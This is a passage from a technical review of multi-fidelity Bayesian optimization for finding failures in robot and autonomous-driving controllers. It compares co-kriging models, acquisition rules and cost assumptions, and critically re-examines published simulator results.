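Co-kriging leaves out useful runs when the two levels match at different settings. Suppose the robot's wheels are 10% larger than its software expects, so that it drives at 2.2 m/s when the command is 2.0 m/s. Without the reaction delay, its margin on the slipperiest floor is 0.57 m. The physics simulator gives 0.78 m at 2.0 m/s and 0.57 m at 2.2 m/s. The run at 2.2 m/s therefore has the exact answer, but co-kriging does not use it once there is a run at 2.0 m/s.

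One remedy is to map each scenario at the higher level to a matching scenario at the lower one. *Continuous Simulation Optimization with Model Mismatch Using Gaussian Process Regression* (Inanlouganji, Pedrielli and colleagues, 2018) includes such a mapping in the general form of its model, but not in the version tested.

### Fixing the scale factor at one

Inanlouganji and colleagues, whose work is motivated by falsification, also set the scale factor to 1. This leaves one fewer parameter to estimate, which helps when there are few real trials. For scenarios run at both levels, they subtract the lower level's result from the higher level's and fit a Gaussian process to the differences.

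For the braking robot and the physics simulator, it is also the right choice. The differences at the four scenarios in the table are −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 and −0.3 m. They depend only on speed, so a Gaussian process with a long length scale for friction would apply the −0.5 m measured at top speed on the grippy floor to the slippery floor too. Adding this to the simulator's 0.21 m gives −0.29 m, the correct margin. The difference is easier to learn than the margin here because the simulator already accounts for friction.

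Even a very inaccurate scale factor of 1 can have little effect on the results if the gap is smooth enough to learn. Inanlouganji and colleagues used low-fidelity approximations to search for the minimum of a mathematical test function. The search got about as close to the true minimum with an approximation that had a correlation of −0.87 with the function as with one that had a correlation of +0.87. With the negative correlation, the learned gap had to reverse the approximation's sign as well as correct its errors. Such a gap is easier to learn for a smooth formula with three or four inputs than for a robot with many settings and few trials.

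Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, used the same structure with a physical machine at the top level, a cart that balances a pole. They were tuning its controller, so their model predicts a cost, with lower values being better. Their kernel is

k = k_sim(x, x′) + δ·δ′·k_err(x, x′)

Here δ is 1 if the first result comes from a physical experiment and 0 if it comes from a simulation, and δ′ is defined the same way for the second result. The error kernel k_err therefore applies only when both results come from the physical machine. The resulting covariances are those of co-kriging with a = 1.

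Marco and colleagues chose the variances after some initial experiments and kept them fixed during the search. They used 0.000016 for the simulator and 0.000384 for the error, so knowing the simulated cost exactly would leave 96% of the variance in the real cost. Simulations could still change the prediction considerably. Before any runs, the predicted cost was 0.04 in simulation and 0.06 on the real machine. A simulated cost of 0.02 would lower the predicted real cost to 0.04, a shift of one prior standard deviation.

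However, a simulated cost of 0.02 would also be five standard deviations below the model's mean for simulated costs. The final controller in one run had a real cost of 0.0194, and simulated costs were systematically lower than real ones, so simulated costs that low were probably common. The 96% therefore reflects how Marco and colleagues set the variances more than how good their simulator was.

### Curved links and the level as an input

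A straight-line link can fail even when the lower level is informative. Suppose a real legged robot recovers from every push that makes it lean less than 20 degrees in simulation, and falls after every push that makes it lean further. The simulated lean predicts the outcome perfectly, but no straight line describes the relationship. A nonlinear link replaces a·L(x) + d(x) with a flexible function of L(x) and x, fitted to the paired runs.

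Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge that linear links are often insufficient for complex models, but they use one because it makes the levels simple to combine. They note that the gap term can still capture some nonlinear differences, and that nonlinear methods need lower-level results even at prediction time and often assume noise-free outputs. Outputs from a physical robot are rarely noise-free. A flexible link also requires learning more from the paired runs, which are already scarce.

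Another option is a single model that predicts the margin from both the scenario and the level. With a Gaussian process, this can be equivalent to co-kriging. For example, if the kernel is an ordinary scenario kernel, multiplied by 0.9 when the two results come from different levels, and the margin variance is 1, the model is co-kriging with a = 0.9 and a gap variance of 0.19. The only restriction is that the gap must have the same length scales as the margin, so the model can't represent a gap that varies slowly when the margin varies rapidly.

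Treating the level as an input also lets the tester use models other than Gaussian processes. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues compared six kinds of model on data from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They described each scenario with 461 numbers, including the road layout and the starting positions of up to 40 other vehicles. They ran 1,000 scenarios at 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second and used the frame rate as the level.

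The measure of accuracy was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, scored 0.83. Gradient boosting, another tree-based method, scored 0.60, and the best linear model scored 0.40. The Gaussian process scored −20.7, far worse than always predicting the average.

Osikowicz and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process did badly because the scenarios had so many inputs, many of them categories such as road type. They also left every model at its default settings. In scikit-learn, the library they used, the default Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero and a fixed length scale of 1 for all inputs. Unless the tester rescales the inputs, the correlation between two runs of the same scenario at 10 and 20 frames per second is practically zero, and the model predicts a score near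 zero for almost every new run. If the driving scores had averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, predicting zero for every run would have given an R² of about −20. The result is therefore weak evidence against a tuned Gaussian process, although 461 inputs is far more than Frazier's limit of about 20.

The random forest's score may be too high. Each scenario appears in the data four times, once per frame rate. Osikowicz and colleagues describe their test splits as random but don't say whether they kept those four runs together. If they held out a random tenth of the individual runs each time, about 99.9% of the held-out runs had the same scenario in the training data at another frame rate. The check would then have the same weakness as removing only the fine result in Le Gratiet's study.

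A random forest also has no separate term for the gap. Osikowicz and colleagues measure the forest's uncertainty by how much its 100 trees' predictions differ. If most trees don't split on the frame rate, many similar results at a low frame rate can make the prediction for the highest one look almost certain. Co-kriging prevents this if the fitted gap variance is realistic.

Trees handle abrupt changes better than smooth models, which all have trouble with margins that jump, such as a driving score that drops by 40% with each vehicle collision. But a standard random forest predicts averages of its training results, so it can't predict a margin below the lowest one in its data. Trained on the four paired runs of the braking robot, all of which passed, it would predict a positive margin for every scenario, including the corner where the robot hits the obstacle.

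## Choosing the next scenario and the level to run it at

A tester with one level only has to choose a scenario for each run. With several levels, the acquisition rule must also choose the level, by weighing what a run would reveal against what it costs. The right rule depends on what the tester wants to find, and for the braking robot there are at least three possibilities:

- The worst scenario is a single point, top speed on the slipperiest floor, where the real margin is −0.29 m. It shows whether the robot can fail, and how badly.
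- The boundary between passing and failing is a curve, from 2.29 m/s at a friction of 0.2 to 2.5 m/s at a friction of 0.245. An operator could use it to set speed limits.
- A collection of many failures would be spread over the corner beyond that curve, and engineers could use it to look for causes.

### Information per unit of cost

*Entropy search* looks for the worst scenario. Marco and colleagues extended it to two levels to find the controller with the lowest cost, and the same steps find the scenario with the lowest margin:

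1. Use the surrogate to estimate, for each scenario, the probability p that it has the lowest margin at the top level.
2. Compute the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which measures in *nats* how uncertain the location of the minimum is.
3. For each possible pair of scenario and level, average over the results the surrogate considers likely, and work out how much the entropy would fall.
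4. Divide that expected fall by the cost of the level, and run the pair with the highest quotient.

For example, if five speeds are equally likely to be the worst, the entropy is ln 5 = 1.61 nats. If one speed has a 90% probability of being the worst and the other four have 2.5% each, the entropy is 0.46 nats. A run that took the surrogate from the first state to the second would gain 1.15 nats of information.

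The division in step 4 is essential because, as Marco and colleagues point out, the rule would otherwise always choose the physical machine, whose results bear directly on the quantity of interest.

A simpler version of the calculation measures information about the real margin H at one scenario, and it is easy to do by hand. The information gained from a run is half the natural logarithm of the variance of H before the run divided by its variance after. In the earlier co-kriging example, H has a variance of 1 m² and the gap has a variance of 0.19 m². The simulator has no noise and uses 1 unit of the budget per run. A real trial has a noise variance of 0.1 m² and uses 60 units.

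| Run at scenario x | Information about H | Cost | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.83 nats | 1 | 0.83 |
| Real trial | 1.20 nats | 60 | 0.020 |
| Real trial after the simulation | 0.53 nats | 60 | 0.009 |

The simulation ranks well ahead, and a real trial would rank first only if it used less than about 1.4 times the resources of a simulation. Repeating the simulation at x would add no information, but the rule keeps selecting simulations over real trials as long as one at another scenario would yield more than 0.009 nats. If the simulated margins at x and a neighbouring scenario have a correlation of 0.8, simulating the neighbour still yields 0.47 nats about the real margin there. Simulation stops being worthwhile only when the surrogate predicts the simulator's margin in every scenario with a standard deviation of about 6.5 cm or less.

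Entropy search itself measures information about where the minimum is, which can lead to a different choice. With the variances, noise and waiting times that Marco and colleagues used, the simpler measure gives 0.02 nats per second for a simulation and 0.15 for a physical experiment, so it would start with a physical experiment. In the run they describe, entropy search started with nine simulations, probably because a very precise measurement provides many nats about the value at one point, but most of that precision doesn't help locate the minimum. After one physical experiment, the search returned to the simulator, which a fixed plan of simulating first and testing afterwards would not have done. It ran three more simulations and finished the exploration with a second physical experiment.

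### Confidence bounds

Another family of rules extends the m(x) − c·s(x) bound used for a single level. Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, assume that the tester knows the largest possible difference ζ between each level and the top one. They search for a maximum. With the signs reversed to search for the lowest margin, each level ℓ gives a lower bound on the top level's margin:

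bound from level ℓ = mℓ(x) − c·sℓ(x) − ζℓ

Each level has its own Gaussian process, fitted only to that level's results, which gives a lower bound for every scenario. The highest of a scenario's lower bounds is the tightest, and the rule selects the scenario x where this tightest bound is lowest. To choose the level, the rule starts with the lowest-fidelity one and checks whether c·sℓ(x) is above a set threshold. If it is, the rule runs the scenario at that level. If not, running x there would add little information, so the rule checks the next level up.

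When ζ is known, the lower levels can rule out most of the range. The braking robot's margin is never more than 0.5 m below the physics simulator's, so the robot can fail only where the simulated margin is below 0.5 m. That leaves about 0.45% of the range, slightly more than the 0.4% where the robot really fails. The kinematic simulator can be wrong by 1.31 m, but it still rules out every speed below about 1.98 m/s, roughly three quarters of the range. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, most runs at the top level fall in or near the region that the lower levels can't rule out.

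A robot tester rarely knows ζ. If the tester guessed 0.2 m for the physics simulator, every scenario would appear safe, because the lowest simulated margin is 0.207 m. The search would still reach the dangerous corner, since it goes to the lowest bound even if that bound is positive. But a tester who stopped once all the bounds were positive would never run the real trial that fails.

The follow-up, *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation with Continuous Approximations* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2017), drops the fixed bound, partly because a low-fidelity level can be accurate in some regions and poor in others. It uses a single Gaussian process that takes the level as an input, and the level can be continuous, like a simulator's time step. The method first selects a scenario by its confidence bound at the top level. It then picks the least resource-intensive lower level that differs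 enough from the top one and is still uncertain enough at that scenario. If no lower level qualifies, it uses the top level.

Cost affects the choice of level through the uncertainty threshold. With two scenario settings, one fidelity setting and a standard smooth kernel, the threshold is the gap's standard deviation times the fifth root of the cost ratio. In the example above, that is 0.44 × (1/60)^(1/5) ≈ 0.19 m. One exact simulation at x reduces the uncertainty there to zero, so the next time the rule selects x, the test is run on the robot.

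This rule therefore switches to the robot much sooner than the information-per-cost rule, and it is less sensitive to cost. If a real trial cost 600 units instead of 60, its threshold would fall from 19 to 12 cm, while the information-per-cost rule would keep simulating until the standard deviation was 2 cm instead of 6.5. Simulating for that long is worthwhile only if the fitted gap variance is right, and a tester with few real trials has little evidence that it is.

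### Locating the boundary

Searching for the worst scenario may never reveal where failures begin. Marques, Lam and Willcox (2018), in *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources*, developed CLoVER, a rule for locating this boundary that uses the unranked model of Poloczek and colleagues. At each scenario, the top-level margin can be clearly negative, within ±ε of zero, or clearly positive. The surrogate gives a probability for each outcome, and the entropy of these three probabilities measures the uncertainty about where the scenario lies relative to the boundary. Marques and colleagues found that an ε of two standard deviations worked well.

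If the surrogate predicts a margin of 10 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the entropy is 0.45 nats. With the same standard deviation, a predicted margin of either 50 cm or −50 cm gives an entropy of only 0.01 nats, so this rule gives a scenario that almost certainly fails the same low priority as one that almost certainly passes.

CLoVER averages the entropy over the whole range of scenarios and estimates how much each possible run would reduce that average. It divides the expected reduction by the resources the run would use, then selects the scenario and source with the highest ratio. After each top-level run, it also runs all the other sources at the same scenario and uses the paired results to re-estimate their discrepancies. On a test formula with three sources, it typically used about half the total resources that the top source alone required.

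Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox (2019), in *mfEGRA*, split the decision into two stages. The first selects the scenario by its *expected feasibility*:

expected feasibility = E[ε − min(|H(x)|, ε)], with ε = 2·s(x)

This score is high when the predicted margin is near zero and grows in proportion to the uncertainty. A predicted margin of zero scores 12 cm if the standard deviation is 10 cm and 24 cm if it is 20 cm. The second stage compares how much a result from each source at that scenario is expected to change the surrogate's top-level predictions. This comparison can give more weight to predictions near the boundary.

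Choosing the scenario first and then the source reduces the number of options to compare. With 1,000 candidate scenarios and three sources, a joint rule scores 3,000 pairs, while a two-stage rule scores 1,000 scenarios and then three sources. But the two-stage rule chooses the scenario before considering the sources, so it can miss a scenario that is worth running only because one simulator needs very little compute for it.

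Boundary rules also suit testers who want a failure probability. Chaudhuri and colleagues draw many random scenarios from a model of how likely each one is, then use the refined surrogate to classify them as passing or failing. Surrogate errors far from the boundary don't affect the estimate as long as the surrogate still classifies those scenarios correctly.

### Collecting many failures

A tester who wants many failures can choose the scenario most likely to fail at the top level. If the prediction is normally distributed, the probability of failure is Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table applies three measures, one for each goal, to the same three scenarios.

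| Predicted top-level margin | Lower bound, m − 2s | Entropy about the boundary | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 m, standard deviation 0.01 m | −0.07 m | 0.01 nats | almost 100% |
| −0.30 m, standard deviation 0.50 m | −1.30 m | 0.31 nats | 73% |
| 0.10 m, standard deviation 0.10 m | −0.10 m | 0.45 nats | 16% |

A search for many failures would run the first scenario, a search for the worst failure would run the second, and boundary entropy is highest at the third. Expected feasibility, which is also a boundary measure, would select the second scenario, where it is 0.55 m, compared with 0.09 m at the third. Two boundary measures can therefore lead to different choices.

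Choosing scenarios by probability alone soon produces near-copies of the first failure. Twenty runs at about 2.5 m/s on the slipperiest floor would all show the same combination of low friction and late braking. A tester can avoid this by requiring a minimum distance between new scenarios and known failures, or by grouping failures by cause before counting them.

*Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) uses a selection rule, entropy search divided by cost, that looks for the single lowest margin, but its main comparison counts the failures found. A search for the minimum often visits failing scenarios, so the count is a reasonable check that the method works. It is weaker evidence about which method would find the most failures if each were designed to do that.

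### Cheap runs where the levels should agree

MFBO-Drive, the method that Osikowicz and colleagues built for driving simulators, uses a simpler two-step rule. It first selects the scenario that has the worst predicted score at the highest frame rate, allowing one standard deviation for uncertainty. It then runs that scenario at the lowest frame rate whose predicted score is within a set tolerance of the prediction for the highest frame rate.

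The third element overrides the choice of level with probability ε (here not the width of a band), running the scenario at the highest frame rate whatever the predictions are. Osikowicz and colleagues added this after preliminary tests in which the standard method ran too many low-fidelity simulations early on and settled on misleading scenarios. Kandasamy and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a search could get stuck at a lower level's optimum in this way.

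The tolerance check partly explains the problem, because it compares two predictions but ignores the uncertainty in their difference. A surrogate with few top-level results may not have learned any difference between the levels. It then predicts nearly the same score for both, and the lowest level passes. The check can therefore allow more low-level runs when there is less evidence about how the levels differ.

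Forced runs are a crude remedy, and the evidence that they help is mixed. The search was about 8% more efficient with ε at zero than at the default of 0.1, though the final results did not differ significantly. Osikowicz and colleagues still prefer 0.1 because some searches were unstable without forced runs. Raising ε to 0.5 made the search about 22% less efficient.

A suitable ε also depends on the cost ratio. The highest frame rate costs six times as much as the lowest, so forcing one run in ten to the highest rate uses about 40% of the budget if all the other runs are at the lowest. If the top level were a robot trial that cost 60 times as much as a simulation, the same ε would use 87% of the budget. To keep the share at 40%, the tester would have to force only about one run in 90.

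The printed pseudocode has no "else" after the forced choice, so a literal copy would go on to the tolerance check and overwrite that choice. The method also removes each scenario from the pool after one run, so it never reruns a low-fidelity failure at the top level to confirm it, and it collects no paired results. A robot tester would need to add that confirmation step. Some other rules are designed to select scenarios where the levels disagree, but this one tends to run those only at the higher level or by chance.

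### What a trial costs

Published tests often use simple estimates of the effort each run takes. Marco and colleagues say that effort can include time and wear, but their experiment counts only waiting time, at 1 s for a simulation and 30 s for a physical run. Shahrooei and colleagues assume effort values of 1 for their low-fidelity simulator and 5 for their high-fidelity one. However, the low-fidelity simulator is the high-fidelity one with noise added or some values rounded, and neither change would obviously make it faster.

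Shahrooei and colleagues also suggest that costs could reflect the difference in accuracy between simulators. This would count accuracy twice, because the surrogate already assigns less expected information to a level with a large gap. Giving more accurate simulators a higher cost would shift the rule's choices back towards the crude simulator.

The time counted for a real robot trial should include resetting the scene. Sandhu and colleagues measured about four minutes per manual trial, so the ratio of 60 used above would fit a four-second simulation. The time spent choosing the next run matters too, since it makes little sense to spend a minute choosing a one-second simulation. *MF-SCBO* (Palazzolo, Binois and Giraldi, 2026) limited an entropy-based rule to problems with at most eight settings because the rule's calculations became too slow on larger ones.

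Small cost ratios between levels can remove the benefit of the cheap ones. Palazzolo and colleagues tested their method on a standard formula with 40 and 100 settings, at costs of 1, 10 and 20. It looked better than the single-level method when they counted only top-level runs, but the single-level method did better for the same total cost, because the many cheap runs had used up the savings. A tester should therefore judge a method by its total cost, including the simulations.

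Costs can also vary with the scenario. Osikowicz and colleagues assume that cost depends only on the frame rate, but acknowledge that a simulation takes longer if the car gets stuck behind other traffic, and that restarting the simulator adds time. CLoVER lets the cost vary with the scenario but assumes that the tester knows it in advance. If the costs are unknown, the tester can fit a second surrogate to the logarithms of the recorded costs and divide by the costs it predicts.

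The possibility of damage is harder to handle. A natural formula for the expected cost of a real trial is

expected cost = cost of the run + probability of failure × cost of the damage

Suppose a run costs 60 units, a crash adds 540 units of repairs, and two scenarios would each yield 0.53 nats. If the first has a 10% chance of failing and the second a 90% chance, their expected costs are 114 and 546 units, so the second yields only about a fifth as much information per unit of cost. The rule would therefore favour the trial that will probably pass, even though the search is meant to find failures. The formula accounts for cost correctly but assigns no value to confirming a failure.

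Making crashes less damaging avoids much of this conflict. The braking robot's margin depends only on where it comes to rest, so the tester could replace the obstacle with a soft foam block. The robot must detect the block at the same distance as the original obstacle, and the tester must still be able to work out where the robot would have stopped. Marco and colleagues protected their machine in a similar way, with a standby controller that took over when the pole became unstable.

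They also gave every unstable controller the same penalty of 0.06 on the real machine. This is acceptable when tuning a controller, because any unstable one is useless. In a failure search, a fixed value would hide the difference between missing the requirement by 1 cm and missing it by 30 cm. The surrogate needs that difference to find worse failures. A failure search should therefore include repairs in the cost of the trial and leave the measured margin unchanged.

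A tester can also set a limit on harm and search only within it. Palazzolo and colleagues fit separate surrogates to the constraints and choose the best candidate predicted to satisfy them. For the braking robot, the constraint could be an impact speed of at most 0.5 m/s. At top speed on the slipperiest floor, the robot would exceed this limit, hitting the obstacle at about 1.07 m/s. If it were travelling at between about 2.29 and 2.34 m/s on the same floor, it would still fail, but the impact would be within the limit. The tester could then confirm the failure without a hard crash, but would have a much narrower range of speeds to find.

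Palazzolo and colleagues assume that the constraints are the same at every level, which is not true here. The physics simulator predicts that the robot always stops in time, so the simulated impact speed is zero in every scenario. A constraint surrogate that pooled those results with the real robot's would predict that even the hardest crash is harmless until real trials showed otherwise. Separately modelling the gap between simulated and real impact speed would fix this, but the tester would have to learn that gap from real collisions.

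## What the simulator experiments found

Published tests of multi-fidelity failure search report savings from a few per cent to a factor of 18. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers chose as the low-fidelity level, how they counted resource use, and which method they compared theirs with.

### Cheap levels made from noise or rounding

In a 2019 workshop talk, *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization*, Inanlouganji, Yaghoubi and colleagues outlined a Bayesian optimizer that uses simple, fast models to help falsify a slow one. In 2022, Shahrooei and colleagues published what they believed was the first test of the idea.

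The experiments used three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of small simulated control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and landing a spacecraft. A trained controller ran each machine, and the search varied four to seven settings, such as the starting position or the mass of the pole. The Gym simulator was the top level. The low level was the same simulator with added noise or rounded values, and was assumed to need a fifth of the computation. Each search had a budget of 25 to 35 runs and was repeated with 15 random seeds. The baselines were random search and Bayesian optimization that used only the top level.

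The multi-fidelity search made 20% to 24% fewer top-level runs than the single-level search when the low level was noisy, and 10% to 20% fewer when it was rounded. Assuming a top-level run takes five times the effort of a low-level run, moving those runs to the low level reduces the total effort by only 8% to 19%.

The multi-fidelity search found slightly more severe failures than the single-level search on the cart-pole and the hill-climbing car. On the cart-pole, its average lowest margin was −0.102, against −0.099 for the single-level search. On the lander, the single-level search found more severe failures, reaching −0.55, compared with −0.49 for the multi-fidelity search with the rounded low level and −0.36 with the noisy one.

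In their 2024 extension of the work, Shahrooei and colleagues summarized the earlier cart-pole result as 3.31 times as many failures for the same amount of computation. Using 16% less computation per run allows only 19% more runs, so the multi-fidelity search would also have to find failures nearly three times as often per run to reach that figure. The 2022 paper doesn't mention rerunning failures from lower-fidelity simulators in the highest-fidelity one, so some of the extra failures may be false alarms.

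A low level that differs only by noise is also an easy case. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) includes a test on a mathematical formula in which 0.5% of scenarios fail. Its low level adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the exact formula. Ten noisy runs use as much of the test budget as one exact run, and averaging them for the same scenario reduces the noise to about 0.03. The multi-fidelity methods beat their single-level counterparts in this test, but there was no systematic gap between the levels for them to learn. The noise in the Gym tasks is a little harder to handle, since it can change how the controller behaves and so shift the average margin.

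### Cheaper runs and cheaper failures

In a larger 2024 study, Shahrooei and colleagues kept the cart-pole and the lander and added three driving tasks: a highway, a merge and a roundabout. They tested searches with two and three fidelity levels, running 750 searches per method with 200 iterations each. This time they reran the low-level failures at the top level and counted only the confirmed ones.

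The table compares the results with two levels to Bayesian optimization at the top level only. The shares of runs and the savings per confirmed failure come from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from those figures and the paper's cost ratios. On the cart-pole, for example, 23.3% of runs are at the top level, and each costs 20.81 times as much as a low-level run. The average run therefore costs 0.233 + 0.767/20.81 = 0.27 of a top-level run, a saving of 73%.

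| Task | Runs at the top level | Saving per run | Saving per confirmed failure | Confirmed failures per run (top-level search = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 23% | 73% | 32% | 0.40 |
| Lunar lander | 27% | 57% | 65% | 1.24 |
| Highway | 11% | 83% | 26% | 0.23 |
| Merge | 8% | 56% | 58% | 1.04 |
| Roundabout | 13% | 84% | 70% | 0.53 |

On the highway task, the average run of the multi-fidelity search took 83% less computation, but the search found less than a quarter as many confirmed failures per run, which erased most of the saving per failure. The multi-fidelity search clearly found more failures in the same number of runs only on the lander task. Shahrooei and colleagues report that searching with the detailed simulator alone found more in the other four tasks. A tester who has plenty of computing time and wants as many failures as possible from 200 runs would usually do better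 with the detailed simulator alone.

The paper gives the merge savings as 2.7% with two levels and 58% with three, but that order contradicts its other results, so the table swaps them. In the three-level merge search, half the runs were at the top level and another 31% were at a middle level that took almost as much computation. The average run therefore took only 17% less computation than a top-level run. To use 58% less per confirmed failure, the search would have had to find about twice as many failures per run as the top-level search, but it found fewer. With the figures swapped, the results roughly agree.

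On that reading, adding a middle level raised the saving per confirmed failure in two tasks, from 32% to 50% on the cart-pole and from 65% to 69% on the lander. It lowered the saving in three others, from 26% to 18% on the highway, from 70% to 61% on the roundabout, and from 58% to 2.7% on the merge. A middle level that takes nearly as much computation as the top one helps little unless it is much more accurate than the low one.

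Shahrooei and colleagues also measured *reliability*, the share of reported failures that were real at the top level. On the cart-pole, it was about 26% higher for the multi-fidelity searches than for searches that used only a lower level. The improvement was about 30% on the lander, 12% on the highway, and larger on the other two tasks. Part of the improvement is automatic, because a failure found at the top level is real by definition. If half of the low-level failures are real, a search that finds 23% of its failures at the top level has a reliability of about 62%, even without choosing better low-level scenarios.

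Confirming low-level failures also takes top-level runs, and the paper doesn't state whether its computation totals include them. The 200 cart-pole runs, 153 of them low-level, took as much computation as 54 top-level runs. If a third of the low-level runs produced failures, confirming them would take 51 more top-level runs and nearly double the total.

The study also included two stronger single-level methods. TuRBO-1 searches a region around the best result so far, expanding the region after successes and shrinking it after a series of misses. πBO uses an expert's guess about where failures lie, here near the edges of the range. TuRBO-1 found the most failures on the cart-pole, highway and merge tasks, and πBO found the most on the lander. The multi-fidelity searches still used less computation per failure found, except on the highway task, where TuRBO-1 used less than the three-level search.

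### Levels that differ in difficulty

In several of these tasks, the higher level is harder for the controller but doesn't model the same machine more accurately. The cart-pole's motor pushes with a force of 10 at the low level, 15 at the middle and 20 at the top. The lander faces no wind at the low level and a wind power of 19.9 at the top. The highway has 23, 24 or 25 other cars, depending on the level. In the merge and roundabout tasks, the top level has the most aggressive drivers.

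Which of these values is most accurate depends on the conditions being simulated. For a landing site without wind, windless simulations are the accurate ones. Shahrooei and colleagues also trained each controller at the top fidelity level, so a failure at a lower level may occur only because the simulated machine differs from the one the controller was trained on.

Run length also differs between levels. A cart-pole run lasts up to 150 steps at the low level and 450 at the top. The safety margin is the lowest value reached during the run, so a shortened run can miss a failure but can't create one. The low level would miss a pole that falls at step 300, however accurate its physics.

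Other differences do concern accuracy. The low-fidelity cart-pole simulator has a noisy position sensor and solves the equations of motion more crudely, and the low-fidelity highway simulator updates 11 times a second instead of 15. But each task mixes several changes, and the results don't separate their effects. The study is reasonable evidence that co-kriging can carry information between two related tasks, but weaker evidence that a crude simulator of a robot can stand in for a detailed one.

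### Costs that are not computing time

For the 2024 study, Shahrooei and colleagues calculated the costs from measurements, with this formula for the top level relative to the low one:

cost ratio = (top-level run time / low-level run time) × cosine similarity of the two trajectories

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. If the top level takes ten times as long as the low level and the similarity is 0.5, the ratio is 5, so the formula treats the low level as if it took twice its real computing time. The gap term also accounts for the low level's inaccuracy, so the formula counts it twice.

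Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of safety. Suppose one simulator places a car 100 m and then 200 m along the road, while the other places it at 95 m and then 205 m. The similarity is 0.9996, but a 5 m difference can determine whether the car hits the one in front.

Some of the resulting cost ratios are hard to explain. The similarity can't exceed 1, so the time ratio must be at least as large as the cost ratio. For the roundabout, the top level would have to take at least 27.2 times as long as the low one, but the only listed differences are in how the other drivers brake and change lanes. For the highway, the cost ratio is 14.5, but the higher update rate and the two extra cars would account for a factor of only about 1.5 (15/11 × 25/23). Low-level runs that end early in a crash may explain some of the rest, but the paper doesn't list the run times.

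The savings depend heavily on these ratios. If the highway ratio were 1.5, the same runs would have taken about three times as much effort per confirmed failure as the top-level search, instead of 26% less. This is not a prediction, because the acquisition rule would have chosen differently at that ratio, but it does mean that readers can't treat the published savings as savings in time.

### A clearer cost, and an early advantage

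Osikowicz and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only MetaDrive's frame rate and checking that computation rises in proportion to it, from 1 unit per run at the lowest rate to 6 at the highest. They first ran 100,000 scenarios at the highest rate to find the one with the worst driving score. They then gave each search 600 units, enough for 100 runs at the highest rate, and repeated each method 50 times.

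They measured progress by *simple regret*, the difference in top-level score between the worst scenario a search has found so far and the worst of all 100,000. Averaged over the whole budget (the area under the regret curve), MFBO-Drive's regret was 36.7% lower than that of random search and 16.8% lower than that of single-level Bayesian optimization with the same kind of surrogate. The 16.8% doesn't mean that the search needed 16.8% fewer runs to reach a given result.

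MFBO-Drive's advantage over the single-level search came early. The difference was significant at 100 units (p = 0.002) but not at 200 (p = 0.094) or any later checkpoint. At 600 units, a randomly chosen MFBO-Drive search had about a 48% chance of beating a randomly chosen single-level one.

Some of MFBO-Drive's early lead comes from the random start. Both methods used their first 60 units on randomly chosen scenarios, but MFBO-Drive also chose the frame rate at random, and each of its scenarios used 3 units on average. So it could try about 20 scenarios while the single-level search tried 10. By 100 units, the single-level search had chosen only six or seven scenarios with its surrogate.

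An early advantage can still be valuable, because 100 units allow fewer than 17 top-level runs, about as many as a tester can often do on a physical robot. But a robot tester's fidelity levels are unlikely to agree as closely as two frame rates of one simulator, which give most scenarios nearly the same score.

The regret calculation also uses top-level scores that the researchers had already computed. In practice, a tester whose worst scenario came from a low-level run would have to use 6 units to confirm it. The tested driver was a simple neural network that comes with MetaDrive. Osikowicz and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluation on a simulator that takes a minute per scenario would take 160 days of computing, which helps explain why they tested a method for slow simulators on a fast one.

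### How much of the gain comes from the cheap level

Schlichting and colleagues report the largest published saving, a factor of 18, for SAVME, their method for the 3D driving simulator with 16 fidelity settings. SAVME relies on counts rather than a Gaussian process. For each value of each setting, it counts how often the faster simulation gave the same pass-or-fail result as the full one within a time limit. It keeps similar counts of which scenario values led to failures, and uses both sets of counts to sample new settings and scenarios.

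Training took 500 iterations on eight types of situation from reports of crashes involving autonomous vehicles, and each iteration ran both the full simulator and the faster one. Schlichting and colleagues then evaluated the result on 100 runs. The baseline drew scenarios uniformly at random and ran them in the full simulator.

The factor of 18 is the product of two gains. Runs took a quarter of the time (a factor of 4), and the share of runs that found a failure rose from 17% to 74% (a factor of about 4.4) because the search chose better scenarios. A search at the top fidelity level could also learn to choose better scenarios, so only the factor of 4 is clearly due to the faster settings.

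The 18-fold speed-up is also the best of three results. The speed-up was 9.3 with a looser time limit and 7.9 with a stricter one. Average run times were almost the same in all three cases, but the share of runs that found a failure was 74% in the best case, 41% with the looser limit and 29% with the stricter one. The paper gives a single result for each limit, so luck in training may explain much of the difference.

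SAVME's savings, however, are in measured run time, and they soon make up for the time spent on training. Even while running both simulators, SAVME overtook the baseline after 50 to 80 minutes. The learned settings also carried over to two new types of situation, where starting with them uncovered 50% to 100% more failures than learning them from scratch.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested separate simulators instead of different settings of one. It used two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, each with a detailed 3D simulator as the high-fidelity level. Autoware Mini's low-fidelity simulator skips the sensors, gives the driving system the exact positions of obstacles, and simplifies how the car moves. FrenetiX's is a lightweight 2D simulator. The low-fidelity simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

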